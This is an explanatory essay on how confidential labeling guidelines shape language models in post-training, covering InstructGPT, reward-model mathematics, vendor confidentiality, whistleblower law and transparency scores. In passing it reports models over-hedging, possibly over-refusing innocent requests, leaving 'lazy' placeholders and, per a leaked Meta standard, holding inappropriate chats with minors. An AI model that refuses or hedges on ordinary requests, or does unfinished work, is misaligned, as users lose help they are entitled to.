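# Confidential labeling guidelines and outside scrutiny of how AI models are meant to behave

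## How labeling guidelines shape a model

After its initial training on internet text, a language model is good at continuing text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train it to do these things in a later stage called post-training. Much of the material for that stage comes from labelers, who are paid to write sample answers or judge a model's answers. Many labelers work through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which recruit and manage them for the developer. For each project, labelers receive annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what makes an answer good and what to do when the qualities of a good answer conflict.

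Developers publish general accounts of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but they seldom publish the annotation guidelines, which labelers usually see under nondisclosure agreements. Someone outside the company who meets an odd or objectionable answer therefore has trouble finding out whether the developer asked for it. Proposed remedies include publishing the guidelines and showing them in confidence to auditors and regulators, though there are also serious reasons to keep them private. How much this matters depends on how far a sentence in a guideline can change a finished model's behavior.

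### One instruction on its way to the weights

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is one of the fullest public records of this process. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask. Among other things, the researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting uncertainty where there is some. The paper gives enough detail to trace that instruction most of the way from the guidelines to the model.

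OpenAI's labeling instructions went first to about 40 contractors, whom the company found through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. In a commercial project today, the developer and the vendor sign a contract and then negotiate the instructions, which cover corner cases and priorities in extensive detail, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback. The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Both sides use the early batches to calibrate, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. The wording of an instruction may well change while labelers are already applying it.

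InstructGPT's labelers wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The labelers also ranked the model's own answers, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. A labeler following the humility instruction would sometimes rank a hedged answer above a blunt one.

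OpenAI then trained a reward model on the comparisons. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the answer that labelers preferred tends to get the higher number. The training data doesn't include the text of the instruction. It records which answers labelers preferred but not why, so the reward model fits whatever pattern separates preferred answers from rejected ones. That pattern could be "admits uncertainty where there is some" or "contains hedging phrases", since both would explain many of the same rankings.

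In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much from the version trained on the sample answers.

The finished model, InstructGPT, hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, though the researchers noted that the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the humility instruction was partly responsible, because labelers rewarded hedging and the reward model learned that preference. They wrote that the exact effect of different instruction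 sets on model behavior needed more study. This is still a rare case of a developer publicly linking a model's habit to a particular instruction to labelers.

### What a guideline contains

Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a vendor's advice to people who set up labeling projects, gives a template for guidelines. It starts with the project's purpose and how the data will be used, followed by a step-by-step workflow, criteria for good work, answers to frequent questions, a style guide covering tone and formatting, examples of good and bad answers, and a grading sheet. Reviewers use the sheet to grade labelers' work for accuracy, tone, "content boundaries" and so on, and can reject work that falls short. A labeler who privately disagrees with the guideline therefore has a reason to follow it anyway.

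Mercor also recommends numbering every version of the guidelines and recording which version applied to each label, because otherwise labels made under outdated rules can end up in training. It warns against letting clarifications pile up in a chat channel, where newcomers will not find them. For InstructGPT, the researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. A model's labels are shaped by a series of versions plus a body of answered questions, which matters to anyone who asks to see "the guidelines".

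The labeling instructions in the appendix to the InstructGPT paper are the best-known example. Labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7 overall, then marked yes or no for whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, among other things. They then ranked the answers. The instructions define three qualities, with examples. A *helpful* answer addresses the question the user meant to ask and, for instance, does not assume that "football" means the American game. A *truthful* answer refutes false premises, so if the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should say that she didn't rather than call the matter unclear. A *harmless* answer avoids harms ranging from physical injury to bad real-world advice.

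For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness. A labeler may favor the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a "high stakes" domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labelers are to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

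However, this excerpt governed the final evaluations. When labelers were producing the training data, they did the opposite and prioritized helpfulness to the user over both truthfulness and harmlessness, according to both the main text and the appendix. Ouyang and colleagues explained that a different order in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later, and that the evaluations reflected "what we really care about". In the appendix, they also worried that a model that learns to refuse may over-generalize and refuse innocent requests.

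A reader who mistook the printed excerpt for the training rules would therefore get the priorities backwards, and the paper gives the correct ones in only a couple of sentences elsewhere. The training priorities plausibly affected how the models behave. The researchers wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they mostly follow the user's instruction, even when doing so could cause harm.

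Other public guidelines differ considerably. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) borrows in part from OpenAI's text but defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". It uses a slider from 1 to 8 and sets no priority between helpfulness and other criteria. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which accompany an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, require labelers to rank two answers by strength of preference and justify the ranking in 10 to 50 words. They also include flags for special cases, such as a task beyond the model's capability.

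The phrase "human preference data" can mislead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 labelers in five countries gave their own opinions, and contrasts this with "preference" labeling that follows an external rubric, as it often does. When labelers apply such a rubric, the preferences they record are largely those of whoever wrote it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences as researchers and, by proxy, to OpenAI's.

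Comparable detail about newer commercial models is scarce. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the technical documentation of six model families and found that developers rarely specify which objective takes priority when objectives conflict. He found no mention of this for GPT-4 and its successors. His list of OpenAI documents contains only papers and technical reports, not the Model Spec, which does address conflicts. The finding therefore concerns what developers disclose about training and labeling.

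His survey also found a case in which labelers were not asked to make the trade-off. For the work behind the first Claude model, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, collected data on the two separately, and adjusted the balance afterwards by reweighting. Even a complete set of that project's guidelines would not have shown how Anthropic balanced the two, which was the project's most important priority.

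### Two guidelines under one public sentence

A constructed example makes the size of the effect easier to see. The guidelines, answers and numbers are all invented.

A user who has drunk two glasses of wine asks how much ibuprofen is safe to take. Answer X gives the maximum dose from the package leaflet and warns about stomach bleeding. Answer Y gives no figure and refers the user to a pharmacist. Guideline A requires labelers to favor the answer that gives an adult the information any leaflet contains, while guideline B requires them to favor the answer that leaves dosing to a professional. Labelers interpret instructions differently, so neither guideline produces full agreement. They prefer X 80% of the time under A and 30% of the time under B.

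Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. As *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets out, it assumes that every answer to a prompt has some underlying reward score. The probability that a labeler prefers X to Y then depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(X \succ Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_X-r_Y)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_X-r_Y=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

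Guideline A yields a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of X. Guideline B yields ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, which favors Y. Careless labeling shrinks the gap, an effect the same paper models with a temperature term. If labelers under A responded to only half of the true gap, they would choose X about 67% of the time.

Next comes reinforcement learning. Suppose X and Y are the only possible answers, and let $q_0$ be the share of X before training and $q$ the share after it. Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on departing from the original model:

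$$q\,r_X+(1-q)\,r_Y-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\;e^{(r_X-r_Y)/\beta}$$

With even starting odds and $\beta = 0.5$, the model trained under guideline A gives answer X about 94% of the time, compared with about 16% for the model trained under guideline B.

The model ends up more one-sided than the labelers were. A penalty weight of 0.5 squares the odds, so a four-to-one preference among labelers becomes sixteen to one in the output. A weight of 1 would have reproduced the labelers' split, and a weight below 0.5 would have exaggerated it further. Labelers don't need to know the weight, and the guidelines don't need to mention it. In real training, there are countless possible answers, the reward model fits the labels imperfectly, and the optimization stops short of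 the optimum, but the effect runs in the same direction.

Both guidelines fit the public sentence "be helpful and safe". One model gives its user a dose and the other gives a referral, yet neither user could show that the developer had broken its word. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and value judgments, and a rule that short would give people no way to debate where the boundaries lie. The Model Spec is far more specific. For instance, it includes two sample replies to a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and it marks the one that opens by demanding an ethical justification as a violation. How much latitude a document that specific leaves to the labeling guidelines is an empirical question.

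### When the labelers are doctors, lawyers and engineers

OpenAI generally had its InstructGPT labelers skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. That is sensible with 40 generalists, but it leaves gaps where mistakes can have serious consequences. Developers increasingly fill these gaps with expert labelers, who are hired for a professional qualification, such as a physician for the ibuprofen question, a lawyer for a lease, or an engineer for a piece of code. Vendors have limited capacity in some specialist fields, so developers must book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead, according to Lambert.

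Hiring experts to label answers changes what the guidelines have to cover. A general guideline can use the word "accurate" with little explanation, but two competent doctors may both find an answer accurate and still disagree about whether the model should have asked about kidney disease before naming a dose. Someone has to decide that, as well as when a symptom warrants sending the user to an emergency room and which country's clinical guidance applies. Lawyers need to know which jurisdiction to assume and when general information becomes advice on a particular case. Engineers need to know how to rate code that works but is insecure. Professions already have standards on many of these points. The guideline's author adopts, trims or overrides them, and the result applies to everyone who uses the model.

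The format of the judgment often changes as well. Instead of choosing between two answers, an expert may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a machine grader (usually another language model) then uses to grade an answer. This rubric differs from the sheet on which a vendor grades its labelers. To continue the constructed example, a rubric based on guideline A might award 5 points for stating the leaflet's maximum dose correctly, 3 for the warning about alcohol and bleeding, and 2 for mentioning a pharmacist. Answer X would score 8 and answer Y would score 2. A rubric based on guideline B might award 5 points for referring the user to a professional and 3 for the warning, and subtract 5 for naming a dose before asking about ulcers, kidney disease and other medicines. Answer X would then score −2 and answer Y would score 5, though a conscientious pharmacist could defend every line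 of either rubric.

A pairwise choice shows only that one answer was preferred to another, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. A rubric scores a single answer against a fixed standard and records the reasons. An expert writes it once, and a machine grader can apply it to thousands of answers. Rubrics also involve less guesswork, because the grader receives the criteria as text, whereas a reward model has to infer them from which answers won. A leaked or published rubric would therefore show more directly than a comparison guideline what earned the model its reward, although the grader can still misapply a criterion. The balance between human choices and machine feedback in current training is not public; Lambert calls it unknown for the latest models.

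### What the developer wanted and what the model learned

A published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a public document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. The effective specification is everything that shaped training, including all versions of the guidelines, the rubrics and the examples, whether or not anyone outside has seen them. OpenAI acknowledges the difference, describing the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and not as a full account of its training or of every internal policy distinction. It also maintains that the document is fully consistent with the behavior OpenAI intends, but outsiders who can't see the guidelines have to take much of that consistency on trust.

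People who argue about what a model is "meant" to do, or about "model intent", tend to confuse developer intent, the behavior the developer asked for, with the learned objective, what the trained model tends to pursue. In the cannonball case, OpenAI asked for humility and got a model that hedged about a pumpkin. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave incorrectly in new situations. A guideline is direct evidence of developer intent but much weaker evidence of the learned objective, because every step between the labeler's choice and the final weights can change the result.

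An outsider can see the published specification and the model's behavior, but not the labeling guidelines. Suppose she asks a model the ibuprofen question a thousand times and gets answer X in 63% of the replies. By the formula above, guideline A would produce almost the same figure (64%) in a model that had favored Y nine to one before training, and guideline B would too (62%) in a model that had favored X nine to one. The developers in the two cases wanted opposite things, but she cannot tell from the replies which guideline was used. External auditability is the ability of someone independent of the developer to check a claim about the model against evidence, and here the claim is about what the developer asked for.

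## How contracts and vendor practice keep the guidelines private

The developer's staff and the vendor's project managers have the guideline that would show an outsider which answer the developer wanted, and the labelers on the project have read at least part of it. It stays private because most of these people owe a duty of confidence, and because companies divide the work so that many of them see only a fragment.

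### The contract between developer and vendor

A developer's contract with a vendor usually contains a confidentiality clause. The vendor may use the client's documents only for the project and may show them only to people who have accepted similar duties. The clause normally covers everything the client hands over, including labeling guidelines that nobody at either company considers sensitive.

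The contracts seldom become public, but companies sometimes cite them to explain what they can't disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did so when it answered a questionnaire from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company would not name the firms that license data to it, or give the prices, because of "contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure". In CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM named four suppliers of licensed data and withheld the payment terms for only one, Webhose, for the same reason. The difference suggests that a developer has some room to negotiate these terms.

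Both examples concern licensed data, where the contract restrains the developer. The confidentiality clause covering annotation guidelines mostly protects the developer, and a party can generally waive a clause that protects it, so the developer mostly decides whether the guidelines stay secret. OpenAI published part of its InstructGPT instructions in 2022, even though it had found some of its labelers through Scale AI. A vendor might object if the document also contained the vendor's own workflow or grading methods, but the developer could remove those parts.

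Vendors also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, summarizes an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational corporations. SOMO counted at least 30 data work platforms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon used 18 of them. A few large clients often dominate a vendor's business, and in one case one technology company accounted for 48% of a vendor's profits. The clients have contracts with several vendors and can move work between them. A vendor that leaked a client's guidelines would therefore risk losing the client as well as facing a claim for damages. SOMO's figures cover all kinds of data work, including data collection, and its five companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the balance of power could be somewhat different in contracts for rating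 chatbot answers.

### What labelers agree to

The vendor passes its duty of confidentiality down to the labelers. Workers who accept a task often have to sign a nondisclosure agreement that bars them from discussing the task outside the platform, according to Dias, a journalist who spent a year mapping platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Telus. The training materials are confidential too. On one of its terms-of-use pages, Appen tells workers who want to discuss confidential information not to "participate in groups or chats outside of the communication methods provided by Appen".

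That sentence covers much more than leaks to the press. Two labelers on the same project who compare notes on a confusing instruction in a private chat would violate it, even if both already have the document. It also sets no time limit of its own. Confidentiality duties can last for a fixed number of years or for as long as the information remains secret, depending on the agreement.

Labelers still talk to each other in the informal groups that Appen's rule targets. Dias found that they use these groups to look for support and for help with instructions, and she was able to investigate only because she joined such groups and approached workers directly. Appen and Meta both declined to answer her questions about how Appen trained the people who moderated content for Meta in Brazil.

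Workers in the United States describe similar restrictions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. AWU-CWA's members work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors. The two groups call on AI companies to let workers organize and bargain without fear of violating "restrictive non-disclosure agreements". Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Because the sample is small and a union helped organize the survey, the percentages are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are nationwide.

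The same survey suggests why few labelers test the limits of the agreements they have signed. The median wage was $15 an hour, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The threat of losing access to tasks would be enough to deter someone in that position, even without a lawsuit. It may deter an expert labeler with a well-paid main job less.

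Monitoring may also discourage labelers from sharing guidelines. In October 2026, the digital rights group noyb was filing complaints against Scale AI over how its training platform Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). The complaints are about surveillance rather than guidelines, but a labeler who feels watched is less likely to copy a document.

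### Codenames and unnamed clients

Many labelers cannot reveal whose guideline they are following because they do not know. Dias reports that job posts on data work platforms very commonly leave out the final client and identify the project by a short description or a nickname. One project on the Telus platform, called "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Dias could not find out who wanted them. SOMO lists Google among Telus's biggest clients, but Telus has other clients, so this is at most a hint that the videos were for Google.

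Another project sought photos and short videos of identity documents, such as passports and gun licenses, from people in six countries who were not told where the material would end up. In the most serious case Dias describes, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in February 2026 that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. Appen was among the suppliers to a secret unit called Big Safari, and a former Appen worker said the company was secretive about the ultimate goal.

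These cases show that vendors hide clients' identities even when workers have strong reasons to ask, but not how often this happens when workers rate chatbot answers. Dias doesn't say how many workers she spoke to, and most of her examples involve collecting images and video. Some labelers do know the client. The Brazilian moderators were working for Meta, and Kirn Gill II, whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote by name, rates search quality for a Google product.

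The missing name makes it harder to check a developer's claims. Suppose a physician leaks guideline B from the ibuprofen example, which tells labelers to leave dosing to a professional. If she knows the project only by a nickname, a journalist can print the text but can't link it to a model. Several developers may be training on medical questions, and each can truthfully decline to comment on another company's documents. The physician may not know whether the client is a chatbot developer or a firm testing someone else's chatbot.

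Finding labelers by starting from the developer is no easier. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a public document on the models' training and testing, lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training sources but doesn't name them. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Dias that outsourcing is a strategy that disconnects workers from the final clients. It also disconnects researchers from the workers, because a researcher who doesn't know which vendors a developer uses doesn't know which labelers to ask.

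### How the work is divided

Even labelers who know the client and are willing to talk see only part of the instructions that define how the model should behave. Developers split projects by subject, because a lawyer and a nurse need different instructions. They also often split projects by vendor, and they revise the guidelines during the work. Someone who worked on a project for two weeks may have seen only one version of one document.

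Labelers never see some of the most important choices, such as how Anthropic balanced helpfulness and harmlessness in its first Claude model, or the penalty weight in the ibuprofen example. Even if the physician disclosed every page she received, those pages would not show how far training had exaggerated the labelers' preferences.

A company that wanted no secrets would still hire specialists for specialist work, so this division isn't necessarily for secrecy. Even so, an outsider trying to reconstruct a developer's full instructions would need documents from many people on different projects, most of whom don't know each other and some of whom have promised not to discuss their work in outside groups.

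The developer doesn't always know what happens further down the supply chain either. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the enterprise AI company Writer stated that where it had used data produced by third parties' employees, it was unaware of those parties' labor practices. The developer's own staff who write the guidelines, choose the vendors and combine the data are probably best placed to describe the whole process. That affects how much whistleblower law can help, because some of it protects only employees.

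### Who can still speak

A developer can publish its own guidelines, subject to any promises it has made to the vendor. Guidelines can also leak by accident, as when Scale AI left client documents in publicly accessible files. A labeler who wants to disclose guidelines deliberately has to rely on the law for protection. The four most relevant measures differ in whom they cover, what a disclosure must be about, and who may receive it.

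California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, gives a typical labeler very little protection. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes independent contractors who rate answers through a vendor, as well as most of the developer's own staff. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

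The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in 2025, would go further if Congress passes it. It would cover independent contractors and protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers the widest range of people, including the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Most labelers fall into these groups. The directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields such as consumer protection, product safety and data protection, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so a labeler in Nairobi or São Paulo who works for a US vendor would probably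 struggle to use it.

The fourth measure is an immunity that Congress added to US trade-secret law in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects contractors and employees from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not expressly cover claims for breach of a nondisclosure agreement, and it does not require a vendor to keep offering tasks to a labeler who makes such a disclosure.

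| Measure | Does it cover a vendor's labeler? | What the disclosure must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Generally no | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if an independent contractor | A violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or supervisors |
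| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, where a member state's law applies | A breach of EU law in a listed field | The company's reporting channel or an authority; the public only under certain conditions |
| Trade-secret immunity (US) | Yes | A suspected violation of law | A government official or lawyer in confidence, or a court under seal |

A guideline can be objectionable without fitting any of these rows. One might, for example, tell labelers to mark down answers that criticize the developer's business partners. Many users would want to know about it, but it wouldn't endanger anyone's life, and no AI statute obviously forbids it. A labeler who sent it to a newspaper would have a weak claim to legal protection in the United States.

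A labeler's legal position might be different if the developer had publicly promised the opposite of what the confidential guideline says. US consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices. If a published specification assured users that the model does not favor the company's commercial interests, a labeler could argue that the guideline made this assurance deceptive, which would give her a suspected violation of law to report. The argument might fail, since a regulator would have to accept that the specification was a claim consumers rely on. Still, a specific public document gives labelers more legal protection than a vague one.

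As the table's last column shows, the laws mainly protect confidential reports to officials, lawyers or people inside the company. An official who receives a guideline this way might investigate and even make the developer change it, but the model's users still would not have read it.

### How much the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of voluntary disclosure. The index, now in its third edition, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each a piece of information that a company could make public. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves, with an AI agent helping to search and people checking what it found.

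Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

One indicator, "Instructions for data generation", covers the instructions a developer gives to each of its five largest sources of human-generated data. According to the scoring note in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, if a vendor deals with the labelers, the developer should disclose what it told the vendor. A developer could therefore earn the point without revealing what the vendor added before passing the instructions to the labelers.

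Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer appear to have earned it, and none of them did so by publishing a guideline.

According to the summary AI21 supplied, its evaluators rate answers for bias, toxicity, misinformation, coherence and accuracy, write a better answer when the model's is poor, and compare each updated model with the previous one. Stanford CRFM noted that the company had not provided the exact instructions but gave it the point for the amount of detail. AI21 reported that an internal team produced all of its new human-generated data, so it had no outside vendor's confidentiality to protect, which made disclosure easier than it was for most companies.

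Writer also paraphrased its guidelines. It described several groups of annotators, including finance specialists who labeled patterns of financial risk and medical experts who rewrote physicians' notes in plain language. Others used a structured rubric to rank the model's outputs by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent. The summary doesn't say which of those three criteria takes priority when they conflict, a question on which InstructGPT's training and evaluation instructions differed, and it would not settle the ibuprofen case either.

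IBM earned the point because it reported acquiring no new human-generated data, so it had no instructions to disclose. Wan and colleagues recall that in the 2024 edition, much of the new information about human labor came from companies clarifying that they didn't use any. But IBM listed "Scale" among its suppliers of licensed data, and if that data includes human judgments, somebody wrote instructions for them. Stanford CRFM also records that IBM used other companies' models, including versions of Mixtral and Phi, to generate training data for purposes such as instruction following and harmlessness. IBM's model may have picked up some of those models' behaviors, along with the effects of whatever guidelines their developers used.

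The score counts two summaries and one "not applicable". All three companies would fail a test of whether an outsider could read the text that labelers followed.

OpenAI got no point. In its submission for o3, it acknowledged that human trainers provide or generate some of the training data. But in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entries for the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions and the labor practices all read "Not disclosed". OpenAI had given one of the fullest public accounts of labeling instructions in 2022, but three years later it gave none for its flagship model. xAI also got no point, but it had not submitted a report, so its score reflects only that the researchers found nothing public.

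The three companies that earned the point were also the top three overall, and all of them sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95, while the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. They conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much priority a company gives it. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for labeling guidelines than for the index as a whole, because two summaries aren't evidence of what would happen to a leading developer that published the full text.

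## The case for publishing the guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters obtained a leaked copy of Meta's internal standards for which chatbot behavior its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The programmer Simon Willison, linking to the story in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on what behavior to expect from these systems. He found the contents grim and understood why Meta had kept them confidential, but he wanted AI developers to be more open about such decisions.

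Most of the writers who have argued for openness at greater length than Willison want developers to publish a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Neither he nor they have asked developers to publish every guideline. The writers make four main arguments, about diagnosis, legitimacy, abuse of power and science. All four can be extended to labeling guidelines, though some of the writers might object.

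### Telling a fault from a choice

When OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would be useful to know when something is "a bug vs. a decision". Lambert develops the point in *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. A strange answer may be what the developer wanted or a side effect of training, and people need to know which in order to tell whether to ask for a repair or argue with whoever made the decision. Lambert adds that users, regulators and courts often care more about OpenAI's goals than about the output of one chat. "Transparency is often a prerequisite for accountability", he writes, because people then know what to try to change.

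In *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, Lambert suggests that governments could require developers to publish specifications. He distinguishes misuse in which a user jailbreaks a model, so that it fails to behave as its developer intended, from misuse in which a user exploits a behavior the developer trained into the model on purpose. In the second case, the developer could reasonably bear more of the liability. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the developer intended.

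In the Time article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argue that once users can recognize unintended behavior, researchers can also collect the cases and study why training goes wrong. They compare a published specification to open-source software, in which problems tend to be found and fixed sooner because many people can read the code.

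These writers are defending specifications, but their reasoning is arguably stronger for labeling guidelines in specialist fields. Alan Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers of general-purpose models serve so many kinds of users that they are unlikely to specify how to handle certain legal questions, for example. But a developer that hires lawyers or doctors as labelers has to give them some instructions on such questions. If the Model Spec doesn't specify whether a model should give the ibuprofen dose, the guideline may be the only written record of the choice.

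However, knowing what a developer asked for often doesn't explain how its model behaves. ChatGPT users used to complain that the model was lazy and left placeholders such as "your code here" where they wanted code. According to Lambert, John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI, explained that the model had no information about how long its answer could be, and that training penalized it for running out of room. If the labeling guidelines had been public and had never recommended placeholders, users could have concluded that the laziness was probably a fault, but they wouldn't have found the cause unless the guidelines also described the penalty. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin fits neither of Altman's categories well, since it probably came partly from an instruction but wasn't what OpenAI wanted.

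Lambert himself doubts that developers should publish the texts closest to training. His example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on a list of written principles. In his article on regulation, he argues that releasing the principles alone isn't the best option, because it's unclear how closely the model's behavior matches them. He thinks human feedback has a similar weakness, and that the principles start to become useful for oversight when the developer also explains why it used them. By the same reasoning, a guideline published without its reasons would be a poor predictor of behavior. Readers could still often use it to answer Altman's question, because that question is about what the developer decided.

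### Rules for contested questions

In some guidelines, the developer decides matters on which reasonable people disagree, such as how much an adult may learn about a drug without seeing a professional, or what counts as an even-handed answer about abortion. Lambert, borrowing a point from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, notes that a chatbot normally gives one answer, while a search engine returns a list of results. A user who asks about a dose and is referred to a pharmacist may therefore never learn that another guideline would have had the chatbot state the dose.

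If a private company makes such choices for a large public, the public can fairly ask to see the rules. Ball and Kokotajlo put this most strongly, arguing that as AI systems become more powerful and spread through the economy and government, people deserve to know what goals and principles developers train the systems to follow, "as a matter of basic democratic rights". They consider this their most important reason. They also point out that the leading companies say they want AI policy to be made democratically, which is impossible if voters don't know what the companies are building. The two men had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so support for this kind of openness isn't confined to people who favor strict regulation.

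OpenAI has accepted a version of the argument. When it published the first draft of its Model Spec, it wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that people should be able to understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) goes further for ChatGPT and its other consumer products, with a commitment that people should have "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models’ behavior". OpenAI says it meets this commitment mainly through the Model Spec itself, and promises further transparency when it adapts behavior in other significant ways, for instance because of local laws.

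A rule about when to withhold a medicine's dose seems important by any ordinary standard. If such a rule appears only in a labeling guideline, OpenAI's principle seems to require the company to disclose it. But the principle doesn't mention guidelines, and OpenAI decides which rules are important. The company could also satisfy the principle by adding the rule to the Model Spec and still keep the rest of the guideline private.

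Publication has already let some members of the public influence the rules. In 2025, OpenAI collected views from over 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. Many of their preferences matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI revised the document after reviewing the disagreements internally. A patients' group or a medical association could do something similar with a guideline on medical answers only if it had access to the guideline.

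Being able to read a rule does not give people a say in it. Chan warns that a developer could respond to public criticism by changing its specification without changing the model. Publishing the guidelines would make this harder, because changing what labelers read normally changes the training data. But Chan also notes that outsiders may lack the time or technical background to use detailed evidence, and Meta's standards ran to more than 200 pages. Few citizens would study such a document, though journalists, professional bodies and people with a particular grievance might, just as architects read building codes on behalf of everyone who enters a building.

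*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Casper and colleagues of the weaknesses of training on human judgments, makes a related comparison with democracies. Elections don't reconcile people's conflicting preferences, but people tend to accept the results more readily than those of less democratic systems. Voters can also replace the people who make the rules, whereas chatbot users can only complain or switch to another chatbot. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports publishing the rules and the reasons for them and providing some way to contest them, but it doesn't obviously require a developer to publish every worked example.

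### Training a model to favor its owner

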